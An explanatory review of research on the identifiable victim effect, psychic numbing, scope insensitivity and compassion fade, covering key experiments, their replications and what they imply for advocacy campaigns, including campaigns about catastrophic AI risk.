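# Identifiable victims, psychic numbing and the success of advocacy campaigns

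## The four effects and the advocacy claim built on them

People often give generously to save a child whose name and face they know, and far less to prevent deaths when nobody yet knows who would die. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this contrast in *The life you save may be your own* (1968), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference on public spending. He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that strangers would swamp the post office with small coins to save her. He then imagined a report that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate, causing slightly more preventable deaths. Few people, he thought, would shed a tear or write a cheque over that. Schelling called the girl's life an individual life and contrasted it with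 a statistical life. In later usage, a statistical victim is a person who will come to harm but whom others know only as part of a number or a probability.

Psychologists and economists have since tested this observation, and a related one about large numbers, in experiments. Campaigners and scholars of politics use the results to explain why some causes win public support while equally serious ones do not. The literature contains four separate claims, and writers often confuse their names.

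### Known against unknown, few against many

Schelling's two cases differ in more than whether the victim is known. There is one girl but several patients. She is sure to die without the operation, while each patient faces only a small added risk. Paying a tax is also less appealing than paying for a rescue. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, narrowed the idea to something researchers could test. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific, known victim than to anonymous victims in the same need, and they compare equal numbers of each. A fair test therefore keeps the number of victims and their need the same and changes only what the donor knows about them.

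Their best-known example does not meet that standard. Jessica McClure was eighteen months old when she fell into a well in 1987. Rescuers needed 58 hours to free her, and over the following months Americans sent her family more than $700,000. Nobody can observe how much they would have sent for an unnamed child in the same well.

Psychophysical numbing is an effect of numbers and does not depend on whether victims are named. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) coined the term in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* for their finding that people judged a measure that saves a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. In one of the tests, described by Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) in *Scope insensitivity*, participants thought it more beneficial to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000.

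Scope insensitivity is the habit of valuing a benefit almost the same however many people or animals it reaches. A donor who would pay $50 to vaccinate a hundred children and only $55 to vaccinate ten thousand is insensitive to scope. Compassion fade is the stronger claim that feeling or helping falls as victims are added, so that someone who would give $50 for one hungry child gives $40 for two. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) uses the term for a drop in both feeling and behaviour.

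A donor can show one of these patterns without the others. Suppose a woman gives $10 for every named child and $5 for every nameless one. She shows only the identifiable victim effect, because her giving rises in proportion to the number of children. Her neighbour gives $20 to any appeal, with or without a photograph, whether it is for one child or a thousand. He is insensitive to scope but shows no identifiable victim effect. An experiment that confirms the identifiable victim effect is therefore not evidence that people grow numb to large numbers. Only compassion fade implies that a bigger disaster draws less total help than a smaller one.

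### The value curves

The differences can be stated exactly as curves. Let v(n) be the response to n victims, measured in money or strength of concern, divided by the response to one victim. If every life has the same value, v(n) = n, and a hundred deaths are a hundred times as bad as one. Dickert and colleagues mention another defensible rule, in which v(n) equals n up to some threshold and rises faster beyond it, because further deaths would threaten the survival of the whole group.

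Under psychophysical numbing, each additional death adds less to how bad the total feels. The usual formula is v(n) = n^b, where v(n) is how bad n deaths feel and b is between 0 and 1. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, takes the shape of this curve from research on the senses. In some studies of brightness b is 0.5, so people judge a light four times as intense to be only twice as bright. If, purely as an illustration, the same exponent applied to lives, ten thousand deaths would feel 100 times as bad as one. One more death would raise the total from 100 to about 100.005, adding about one two-hundredth of what the first death added.

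On this curve, total concern keeps rising with the number of victims, but concern per victim falls. Ten thousand victims together draw a hundred times as much concern as a lone victim, so each of them counts for a hundredth as much. If b is close to 0, the curve is nearly flat, which is the plain form of scope insensitivity. With b at 0.05, ten thousand victims draw only about 1.6 times the response to one.

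A curve for compassion fade must eventually fall as the number of victims, n, grows. It might rise for the first few victims and fall once people stop seeing them as individuals. The formula n × e^(−n/10), where e is about 2.718, has that shape and peaks at ten victims. Ten victims then draw about four times the response to one, and a hundred draw about half of one per cent of the response to one. Slovic's own sketch is more severe, with the peak at a single victim and a decline that may begin with the second. Dickert and colleagues write this version as a negative power of n, which is 1/√n when the exponent is −1/2.

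| Number of victims | Equal value: n | Diminishing value: √n | Falling from the first victim: 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

Slovic proposed the falling curve to explain why outsiders did so little during genocides such as the one in Rwanda in 1994, in which the killers murdered about 800,000 people. If concern followed the square-root curve, outsiders would have cared about 894 times as much about the genocide as about a single murder, and their inaction would still be unexplained. Slovic therefore argues that diminishing value cannot account for indifference on that scale, and that concern must undergo something closer to a collapse. The difference between the curves matters because evidence that people undervalue additional victims is much easier to find than evidence that additional victims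 reduce total concern.

Both refugee camp plans save 4,500 people, so a curve drawn over lives saved gives them the same value. The curve predicts a preference for the small camp only when it is applied to the deaths that remain. If everyone in the camp would otherwise die and the badness of deaths grows with their square root, saving 4,500 people in the small camp cuts the badness from about 105 to 81, a gain of 24. In the large camp, the same rescue cuts it from 500 to about 495.5, a gain of 4.5, which is less than a fifth as much. A simpler explanation is that people may be responding to the percentage saved, which is 41 per cent in the small camp and 2 per cent in the large one. The comparison of the two camps cannot separate these explanations.

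### Where "psychic numbing" comes from

Psychic numbing is the broad name for the whole phenomenon, in which people lose feeling about deaths when there are very many of them. The term originally described a defence against trauma. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed several dozen survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for his book *Death in Life*. In Michigan Public's *What survivors of trauma have taught this eminent psychiatrist about hope* (2023), he explained that people who undergo extreme trauma either close down or open out. He had called the closing-down psychic numbing, "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel." The critic Alvarez (1970) quotes Lifton's rendering of the survivor's logic: "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place." Lifton later extended the idea to people far from any blast. In an interview on Columbia University's *Dr.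 Robert Jay Lifton* page, he describes a public that took in the possibility of nuclear war and then numbed itself to the knowledge.

Slovic credits Lifton with the phrase "psychic numbing", but he describes Lifton's subjects as rescue workers who had to stop feeling in order to function, whereas Lifton's own accounts centre on survivors. In both versions, the numbed person is close to the horror and has too much to feel. Slovic instead attributes the indifference of a newspaper reader who turns the page on a famine to a lack of affect, the quick feeling of good or bad that accompanies a thought or picture and guides judgement. A face arouses affect, but a death toll arouses hardly any. Dickert and colleagues allow for both explanations, since the emotion may never arise or people may damp it down to avoid being overwhelmed.

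The meanings of these terms have kept shifting. In 2007 Slovic used "psychic numbing" for the falling curve. In *Valuing life* (2024), he uses it for the flattening curve and calls the falling one compassion fade or compassion collapse. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) also apply "compassion fade" to the weaker response to unidentified victims and to small proportions, so the term covers nearly everything described above. Two papers that report "compassion fade" may therefore have measured different things, and it is safer to rely on what the researchers varied than on the term they used.

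### How large is an effect?

Researchers in this field report the size of an effect in one of two ways. One is the correlation r, which measures how closely two quantities move together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation. In an experiment Slovic describes, Swedish students could donate to hungry children. The correlation between how positive the students felt about donating and how much they gave was 0.52 when they saw a single child and 0.19 when they saw two children together. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, here about 27 per cent for the single child and under 4 per cent for the pair.

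The other measure, d, suits experiments that compare two groups. Researchers subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If people who see a named child give $2.50 on average, people who see statistics give $2.00, and the standard deviation is $2.00, then d is 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If gifts follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the named child gives more than a randomly chosen person who saw statistics about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

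The two measures, r and d, can be converted into each other. In an experiment with two equal-sized groups, r measures how closely gifts track group membership. When effects are small, d is roughly twice r, so an r of 0.05 corresponds to a d of about 0.1. Neither number alone shows that an effect is real, because chance can easily produce a d of 0.25 in a study of forty people.

### From the laboratory to the campaign

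Long before anyone tested the idea, fundraisers assumed that a known victim moves people. Jenni and Loewenstein point to the "poster child" of medical charities and to the life stories that accompany appeals against malnutrition. They also describe the American debate over "three strikes" laws, which impose life sentences on repeat offenders. Supporters told stories of people attacked by repeat offenders, and opponents told stories of fairly harmless offenders who faced life in prison. Both sides had vivid individual cases, so vividness alone could hardly have settled the debate. Slovic takes the psychology furthest into politics, arguing that numbness to statistics helps explain why citizens let their governments ignore genocide. He writes that this account is incomplete and needs further testing.

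The claim about advocacy comes from political scientists who study international campaigns, above all Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. They hold that issues involving bodily harm to vulnerable people attract the most support. The psychological effects seem to explain why: a campaign against torture can show the public one injured person, while a campaign about trade rules mostly has figures. If that is correct, causes begin at a disadvantage when their victims are unknown, in the future, or all of humanity. Preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI (mass death, loss of human control or extinction) is such a cause. On one view, the effects are strong and do explain which campaigns succeed. Sceptics point to failed replications and think the effects are weak or absent, in which case something else must explain these campaigns' success. One could also accept the effects but reject the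 inference, because people might well give more to one known child in an experiment while campaigns win for reasons that have little to do with sympathy, such as a clear culprit or an existing law.

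## The view that one known victim moves people more than statistics

The case for linking sympathy to successful campaigns rests on a few experiments published between 1997 and 2007. The researchers wanted to know whether people do more for a known victim, and why. The reason matters to campaigners because a charity should tell a life story if people respond to vivid detail. The story hardly matters if they respond to the certainty of a death, and the charity should then stress that a child will die without help.

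### Four candidate causes

Jenni and Loewenstein pointed out that a girl trapped in a well differs from a statistical victim in several ways. She is more vivid because people have seen her face and her tearful parents on television. Her death is certain unless somebody acts, whereas a statistical death is only likely, and people tend to find a sure loss worse than a gamble with the same average loss. Most would rather take a fifty-fifty chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure. The public also judges her case after the accident, when questions of blame are hard to avoid, but judges most safety measures before an accident happens.

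A single known victim also makes up the whole of the group at risk, which Jenni and Loewenstein call the reference group. If 120 people are likely to die in air crashes this year, they are a tiny share of the millions who fly. But once a plane has crashed and killed all 120 people aboard, the victims are 100 per cent of its passengers.

To separate these causes, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in only one respect. In their first study, 86 people rated the importance of each scenario on its own, with the two scenarios in each pair scattered among other questions. Another 41 people saw each pair side by side and said which case was more important. If a preference shows up in separate ratings but vanishes in direct comparison, people presumably would not defend it on reflection. The table gives the number of people who favoured the case that the proposed cause would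 lead people to favour, the number who favoured the other case, and the number who thought the two equal.

| Cause | Case expected to seem more important | Rated separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A young secretary hurt in a crash, rather than "a person" | 8 / 13 / 64 | 4 / 1 / 35 |
| Certainty | Exactly ten deaths from bad yogurt, rather than about ten | 26 / 6 / 54 | 11 / 8 / 19 |
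| Timing | Someone already exposed to a pesticide, rather than about to be | 12 / 24 / 50 | 7 / 9 / 25 |
| Share of the group | Saving 25 of 25 who die at one interchange, rather than 25 of 50,000 nationwide | 44 / 13 / 29 | 21 / 3 / 17 |

Most people thought the two cases were equally important in every pair except the one about shares. In that pair, about half preferred to save all 25 people at the interchange, even when they could see that both programmes saved 25 lives. Certainty mattered only in the separate ratings. On timing, the raters leaned towards prevention, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires.

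The second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, first tested whether the combined effect existed. Participants imagined running a hospital that had refused to pay for a measure with a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a child from lead poisoning. They felt more responsible for the death if the measure was a treatment for a child already in the hospital than if it was a screening programme for the whole community. New scenarios then retested each cause. The share of the group again had the clearest effect, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Participants gave higher priority to a road project that would save two pedestrians a year when they read that those two were half of the deaths at the intersection rather than two of 1,700 deaths across Pennsylvania. They were no more supportive of rescuing a man trapped by an earthquake when a news story about him included his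 job, his family and his photograph.

Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that "percentage of reference group saved effect" might be a more accurate name for the identifiable victim effect. This is awkward for the view that the poster child works through sympathy, but rating priorities for public spending is different from giving away one's own money. Jenni and Loewenstein also acknowledged that a programme saving 25 people out of 25 may simply sound more effective, or more believable, than one saving 25 out of 50,000.

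### A victim about whom donors know nothing

The cleanest test came six years later, in Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003). They doubted that percentages fully explained the effect, but they saw a problem with experiments that describe a victim to donors, because any detail, even a first name, may attract sympathy for its own sake. Donors' responses to a photograph of a small girl, for example, could reflect their feelings about small girls as well as the effect of knowing who needs help. Small and Loewenstein therefore told donors nothing about the victim and varied only whether somebody had already chosen who would receive the money.

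In the laboratory version, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, then drew cards that let half of them keep the money and made the other half return it. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, and knew that person only as a number. Some drew the number from a bag just before deciding how much to give, and the others drew it just after. Nobody learned whose number it was. Students who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, against $2.12 from the others, a medium effect (d of about 0.6). More than 80 per cent of each group gave something, but 46 per cent of those who drew the number before deciding gave away half or more, compared with 19 per cent of the others.

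In the field version of Small and Loewenstein's experiment, assistants approached people at the airport and in shopping centres around Pittsburgh, and 234 people completed an unrelated survey for $5. Each then received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for needy families. The letter briefly described four families on the waiting list, without names, and asked for money towards a house for one of them. Half the letters said the charity had already chosen the family, and half said it would choose later. Neither version identified which family would get the house. When the charity had already chosen, people gave $2.93 on average and 69 per cent gave something, compared with $2.33 and 57 per cent when it had not.

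Small and Loewenstein showed the letters to another 42 students, who thought the charity looked equally well organised and the family equally needy whether or not the charity had already chosen the family. Differences in vividness or in the share of the group saved can't explain the result either, since all the donors read about the same four families and the same single house. However, the effect in the field experiment was not large (d was about 0.26) and was at the very edge of statistical significance. In the laboratory, Small and Loewenstein assigned students to conditions in whole sessions of ten, so one unusually generous session could have moved the average.

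The experiments also did not show why it should matter that a victim has already been chosen. The 42 students reported no more sympathy for a family already chosen than for one still to be chosen, and Small and Loewenstein admitted that they had no evidence about the mechanism.

### Feeling and calculation

In *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, Loewenstein and Small (2007) argue that two mental processes, sympathy and deliberation, govern help for strangers. Sympathy is caring but irrational, like the brainless scarecrow in *The Wizard of Oz*, and responds to whatever is near, new, vivid or similar to oneself. Deliberation, like the heartless tin man, is rational but uncaring. It lets people work out who is worst off and whether help would do any good, but gives them little urge to act. The same person may hand money to a beggar on impulse and give to a general welfare fund after deciding that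 it does good work. The two processes also interfere with each other. Someone who feels moved readily finds reasons why the victim deserves help, and someone who feels nothing looks for an excuse to refuse.

Loewenstein and Small also mention an unpublished study in which they repeated the laboratory procedure with the numbered losers but measured emotions instead of gifts. People reported more sympathy when they had already drawn the loser's number. If a definite target stirs up emotion in general, people should also be harsher on a definite wrongdoer. Small and Loewenstein found this in a later experiment on punishment, and participants' anger partly explained the harsher penalties.

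According to the theory, careful thought can weaken an existing feeling but cannot easily create one. Prompting donors to think should therefore reduce what they give to a known victim and leave gifts to statistical victims about the same. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested this unusual prediction in the best-known experiments in the field, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*.

### Four studies with Rokia

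All four studies used nearly the same procedure. Researchers recruited people on and around a university in Pennsylvania and paid them five one-dollar bills for completing a short survey about technology. Each participant received an envelope and a letter inviting them to give any part of the $5 to Save the Children. One version of the letter showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was "desperately poor" and in danger of severe hunger. The other listed facts about food shortages in Africa, including that more than three million children in Malawi were affected and that 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately.

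| Study | Condition | Mean gift, Rokia letter | Mean gift, statistics letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (121 people) | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 2 (99 people) | Lesson worded as "more" to individuals | $1.00 | $1.12 |
| 2 | Lesson worded as "less" to statistics | $1.37 | $1.43 |
| 3 (159 people) | Each letter alone | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 3 | Rokia's story with the statistics added | $1.43 | – |
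| 4 (165 people) | Questions about feelings first | $2.34 | about $1.50 |
| 4 | Arithmetic first | $1.19 | about $1.50 |

In Study 1, half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. Small and colleagues wanted to learn whether this knowledge would make people more generous to statistical victims or less generous to known ones. They concluded that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," because gifts to Rokia fell by half and gifts in response to the statistics barely changed.

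Participants who read that people give "more" to known victims might have taken this to mean "too much" and cut their gifts to please the researchers. To test this possibility, Study 2 gave everyone the lesson but reworded it for half of them to say that people react less to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. Study 2 had no untaught group for comparison, but its gifts to Rokia were as low as those from people who had read the lesson in Study 1.

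Study 3 dropped the lesson and put the statistics in the same letter as Rokia's story. The combined letter raised an average of $1.43, which was 40 per cent less than Rokia's story alone and not significantly more than the statistics alone. A rival explanation for this result is that a gift of two dollars seems too small to matter when millions of people are hungry.

Study 4 was an attempt to rule that out. Before seeing the letter, some participants did sums, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby". The sums had nothing to do with famine and could hardly have made the problem look bigger. Yet people who had written about feelings gave Rokia $2.34, and people who had done sums gave about half as much. The statistics letter raised about $1.50 after either task. Because everyone did one task or the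 other, the study cannot show directly whether the sums lowered gifts to Rokia or writing about feelings raised them. But her story raised $2.38 in Study 3, where people did neither task, and that is very close to $2.34, so the sums probably lowered gifts.

These studies fit the theory well, but they are a weaker test of identification than the Habitat for Humanity experiment. Small and colleagues compared a letter about one girl with a letter about millions of people, so the number of victims changed along with what donors knew about them. Rokia's letter also included a promise that a gift would change her life for the better, and the statistics included nothing comparable. The direct evidence about emotion is thin too. In Study 1, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings and gifts were more closely correlated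 among people who read about Rokia and had read no lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39), but with only about thirty people in each group, chance could easily produce that gap.

### One child or eight

In experiments at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, researchers addressed both weaknesses by varying identification and number separately and asking about emotions more precisely. For *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) told students about either one sick child or eight who needed a new drug to survive. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels, then about $300,000, whether for one child or all eight. The treatment would go to all eight or to none, so the share of the group that donors could save was the same in both cases.

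In the first study, 247 students stated how much they would give. They offered an average of 47 shekels for one child and 44 for eight when they knew nothing about the children, and 84 for one child and 43 for eight when they saw ages, names and photographs. A name and age alone did not raise offers for the single child by a statistically significant amount, so the photograph seems to have been important. Kogut and Ritov concluded that identifying victims increases help for a single victim but does little for a group, a claim now known as the singularity effect.

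In their second study, Kogut and Ritov asked 112 students how "worried, upset and sad" the story had made them, on a scale from one to seven. Ratings averaged 5.3 for the single identified child, 4.0 for a single anonymous child, and 4.4 for the group of eight, whether or not the children were identified. The amounts students offered to give followed roughly the same pattern. When Kogut and Ritov adjusted for distress, the single identified child's advantage in offers shrank and was no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if distress were part of the cause. In a third study, which used real money, students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight, and the single child again caused more distress.

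The link between distress and giving was modest, though. Distress correlated with the amount given at 0.30 in the second study and 0.23 in the third, so it was associated with 5 to 9 per cent of the variation in giving. Ratings of sympathy and compassion, which one might expect to matter most, did not differ between the groups. Perhaps everyone feels obliged to claim compassion for a sick child, as Kogut and Ritov suggested, or perhaps people gave partly to relieve their own discomfort.

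A second paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), found larger differences in real gifts. Students who had just earned 20 shekels gave on average 10.71 to one identified child, 6.59 to one anonymous child, 5.03 to eight identified children and 8.17 to eight anonymous ones. Kogut and Ritov could not explain why photographs reduced gifts to the group. They also checked whether donors thought the single child's family had a bigger bill to pay. When the cost per child was the same in both cases, students still offered more for the single child, 39 shekels against 28, although these offers were hypothetical.

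In another experiment, the researchers replaced the sick children with gifted ones who needed money for a special study programme. A name and photograph raised offers for a single child only when the child came from a poor family. This time, sympathy differed between the groups and statistically accounted for the pattern of offers. The emotion that seems to matter therefore differed between the two papers. The students rated their sympathy after naming a sum, and this order may have led them to report feelings that matched the sum.

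The same paper contains evidence that feeling and calculation can lead to different choices. Students who saw only one identified child gave an average of 9.50 shekels, while those who saw only a group of seven gave 5.60. The preference reversed among students who saw the child and the group side by side and could give to only one of them. Their gifts averaged 5.29 shekels for the group and 2.29 for the single child. Kogut and Ritov explain that seeing both cases at once makes the number of victims hard to ignore. They draw on earlier research by Hsee and Rottenstreich, who found that people relying on feeling notice whether there is a victim but hardly notice how many there are, while people who calculate respond roughly in proportion to the number.

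Comparison may also explain why a detailed description of the victim had so little effect in Jenni and Loewenstein's research. Their participants read about several accidents and poisonings in quick succession. Kogut and Ritov suggest that people who judge one victim after another react to each much as they would to a member of a group.

### Advice for a campaign

The last two sets of experiments each failed a later replication attempt, according to the entries for *Sympathy and callousness* and *The "identified victim" effect* in the open-science group FORRT's atlas of replications. If the original results are right, however, campaigners can draw quite specific advice from them.

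The campaign should show one person, with a name and a photograph, whose need is obvious. A picture of her whole village would move people less. The appeal should make clear that the money will help her, because even anonymous families on the Habitat for Humanity list attracted more donations when the charity had already chosen them. In *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy*, Dickert and Slovic argue that people feel more sympathy when they can picture the victim, and a single identified person is the easiest to picture.

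The campaign should leave out the totals, because including them cut the gifts to Rokia by 40 per cent. It should also avoid inviting calculation, whether by quoting the cost per life saved or by comparing its case with others. When Kogut and Ritov let students divide their money between the single child and the group, the two together received 5.49 shekels, far less than the single child received when presented alone. If a campaign must give a figure, Jenni and Loewenstein's results favour a small denominator, such as all 25 deaths at one interchange rather than 25 of the 50,000 on the nation's roads.

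On this view, some causes have an advantage unrelated to their merits. Jenni and Loewenstein cite the 1993 debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, in which opponents could name workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could only forecast jobs for people nobody could yet identify. Jenni and Loewenstein add that if policy favours identified victims, advocates have an incentive to emphasise the ones their own proposal would save.

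The advice has limits even if the experiments are sound. Careful thought may help victims who arouse little sympathy. Small and colleagues describe a study by Skitka and others in which people decided which AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. Liberals and conservatives alike gave less to patients they blamed for their own infection when a distracting task kept them from thinking carefully, but without the distraction the liberals helped blamed and blameless patients equally. Legislators are also in a different position from individual donors. A committee that divides a health budget must weigh competing claims, much like the students who had to choose between one child and a group of seven, and most of the money those students gave went to the group.

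## The view that feeling weakens as the number of victims grows

In Kogut and Ritov's study, students gave less to eight sick children than to one. Slovic thinks a similar limit on feeling is behind the world's inaction during genocides. He argues that people rarely act on information unless they feel something about it, and that feeling depends on attention and on images, which may be pictures, sounds or memories. A death toll brings nobody in particular to mind. People also pay less attention to groups, because they see an individual as a coherent whole and form clearer impressions of one person than of many. Outsiders learn about mass killing largely through numbers, so they feel little and do little to stop it.

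Slovic suggests that feeling weakens as the number of victims grows because quick feelings evolved to protect people and their small groups from dangers they could see, and are poorly suited to a massacre on another continent. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would have risked his life for one suffering man but could talk calmly about nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

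In 2004 the nightly news on the American network ABC spent a total of 18 minutes on the genocide in Darfur, a region of Sudan, while NBC spent five minutes and CBS three. That December a tsunami struck South Asia and killed more than 200,000 people. Television covered it intensively and private donations exceeded $1 billion, so a huge death toll does not by itself prevent compassion. Slovic would attribute the stronger response to the pictures. But tsunami victims needed money, whereas stopping the killing in Darfur meant confronting a government. That alone might explain the weaker response to Darfur, though experiments can hold such differences constant.

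### Refugees, diseases and waterfowl

In the study of the two refugee camps, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students on an economics statistics course to imagine that they governed a small developing country and to compare aid programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would supply clean water against cholera, one to the small camp and the other to the large one, and each would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees. Students compared each of these with a domestic programme for roads or jobs, never one with the other, and marked their preference on a scale from −6 to 6, on which positive numbers favoured the refugees. The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20, so students leaned slightly towards the refugees when the camp was small and slightly towards roads or jobs when it was large.

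Students might sensibly have avoided the large camp because a small supply of water could start a riot there, or because people who had recovered could catch cholera again. When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked the students to explain their views, only one mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, but several of those gave it as a reason to help the large camp.

In a second study, which tested these reasons more directly, 162 students judged whether a country should send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. Each student considered eight situations on separate pages. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 on average for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large camps 59 per cent of the time. If they had feared riots, they should have marked the large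 camp down most when it had hardly any water, but they marked it down just as much when it already had nearly enough. Only 60 per cent understood, though, that the plane would save about as many people in either camp. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues left out the 17 per cent who thought it would save more in the small one.

This study also helps show whether people follow a curve of diminishing value or simply the percentage saved, which the first study left open. In the large camp, the plane raised the share of victims with clean water either from 5 to 7 per cent or from 93 to 95 per cent. If the badness of deaths grew with the square root of their number, the second increase would be worth about four times the first, because it brings the toll closer to zero. Averaged over both camps, students rated help only about half a point higher when more victims already had clean water. The difference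 in ratings between the camps was far larger, which suggests that percentages mattered more than the curve.

In a third study, 165 students imagined running a charity and said how many lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. The treatments were for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About two-thirds of the students said a treatment must save more lives if its disease killed more people, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28 per cent gave the same number for every disease, with a median of only 100.

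These results depend heavily on the procedure. *Numbing or sensitization* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two studies with a total of 4,799 people. The water plane scenario produced the original pattern in both attempts. The comparison with roads and jobs reversed the original result in all three attempts, with people preferring to save the 4,500 refugees in the larger camp.

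Economists found a different kind of insensitivity while preparing for a lawsuit. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska and killed as many as 250,000 birds. Officials seemed likely to base their damages claim on contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay to protect something that nobody buys or sells. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed people at shopping malls about preventing the accidental deaths of migratory waterfowl. Different versions of the questionnaire mentioned 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, roughly the range of deaths in real spills.

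The average payments usually quoted from the study are $80, $78 and $88. Household budgets are too limited for payments to rise in full proportion, since $80 for 2,000 birds would mean $8,000 for 200,000. But Desvousges and colleagues expected people to pay noticeably more to prevent a hundred times as many deaths, and people did not.

### One child or two

The waterfowl answers are roughly flat, so they are evidence of scope insensitivity. Slovic's account of genocide requires the response to fall as the number of victims grows, and the main evidence that it falls as early as the second victim comes from *Compassion Fade*. In the first experiment, 208 Swedish students said how much of 70 kronor they would give to Rokia, to a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or to both together. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the pair. In the second experiment, 168 students who had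 just earned 70 kronor gave an average of 24.5 to one child and 21.5 to two.

Students also felt less positive about giving to two children than to one. After adjusting for those feelings, gifts to one child and to two did not differ significantly in either experiment. Adjusting for distress had a similar effect in Kogut and Ritov's research. In the first experiment, students thought a gift to two children was a little less likely to make a real difference, but this belief did not explain why they gave less.

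The result with real money is weak. The pair received only 12 per cent less than a single child, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a fall but not a rise. In another experiment in *Compassion Fade*, researchers recorded activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling while 107 students decided what to give. The muscle was more active when the students saw one child than when they saw two, but average gifts differed by only 1.5 kronor.

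Smiling in response to a starving child may reflect the pleasure that people expect from helping rather than compassion. If so, that pleasure fades as the number of victims grows, but sorrow for them may not. *Helping one or helping many*, a statistical summary of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, is broadly consistent with this explanation. It found that larger groups received less help, and that people expected helping them to feel less good and have less impact.

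### Attention, shortcuts or self-protection

Slovic attributes the weakening of feeling to limited attention, but psychologists have proposed other explanations, which make different predictions. People might judge a rescue by the proportion of victims it saves, or by a single image of a typical victim. They might also feel a great deal for a crowd and suppress that feeling.

| Explanation | Response as the group grows | What should weaken the effect |
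|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Feeling falls, perhaps from the second victim | Presenting the group as a single unit |
| Judging by proportion | Support follows the share saved | Hiding how many people are at risk |
| Judging by a typical image | Support stays about the same | Making people compare quantities |
| Suppressing compassion | Feeling falls only if helping looks costly | Removing any prospect of a request for money |

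The attention account has some direct support. Dickert and Slovic found that people felt less sympathy for a child when they could also see pictures of other children. In the third study of *Compassion Fade*, describing several children as a unit reversed the decline in feeling and donations. Explanations based on proportions or fear of the cost would not predict this, since the number of children and their needs did not change.

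Proportions explain a different set of results. Slovic describes an experiment in which students rated their support for new airport safety equipment. Some read that it would save 150 lives, and others that it would save 98 per cent of 150 lives. The second group was more supportive, although 98 per cent of 150 is only 147. Even students who read "85 per cent" (about 128 lives) were more supportive than those who read "150 lives". Most people know that 98 per cent is close to the best possible result, but they have no similar scale for 150 lives. Proportions cannot explain why Kogut and Ritov's donors preferred one child to eight, because all of the children would have been treated in either case.

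The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues proposed that people often replace a question about a quantity with a question about a typical example. Someone who reads about 20,000 dying birds may picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and choose a payment that matches how bad the picture feels. The picture is the same for 200,000 birds, so the payment should be too. An experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich fits this idea, since donors who saw photographs gave about as much to save one panda as to save four. The idea could explain why donations stay flat as the number of victims grows, but not why two children would receive less than one.

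The psychologists Cameron and Payne proposed in 2011 that people feel more for a crowd than for one victim, at least initially, but then suppress the feeling when they realise that caring about so many victims would be expensive and painful. If so, compassion should fall with numbers only when people expect to be asked for help. Cameron and Payne had 120 participants read about one child or eight children in Darfur. Half knew they would later have to say how much they would donate. Those participants reported more compassion for one child than for eight, while the others reported more for the eight. Limited attention cannot easily explain this result, since eight faces are just as hard to take in whether or not a question about money follows.

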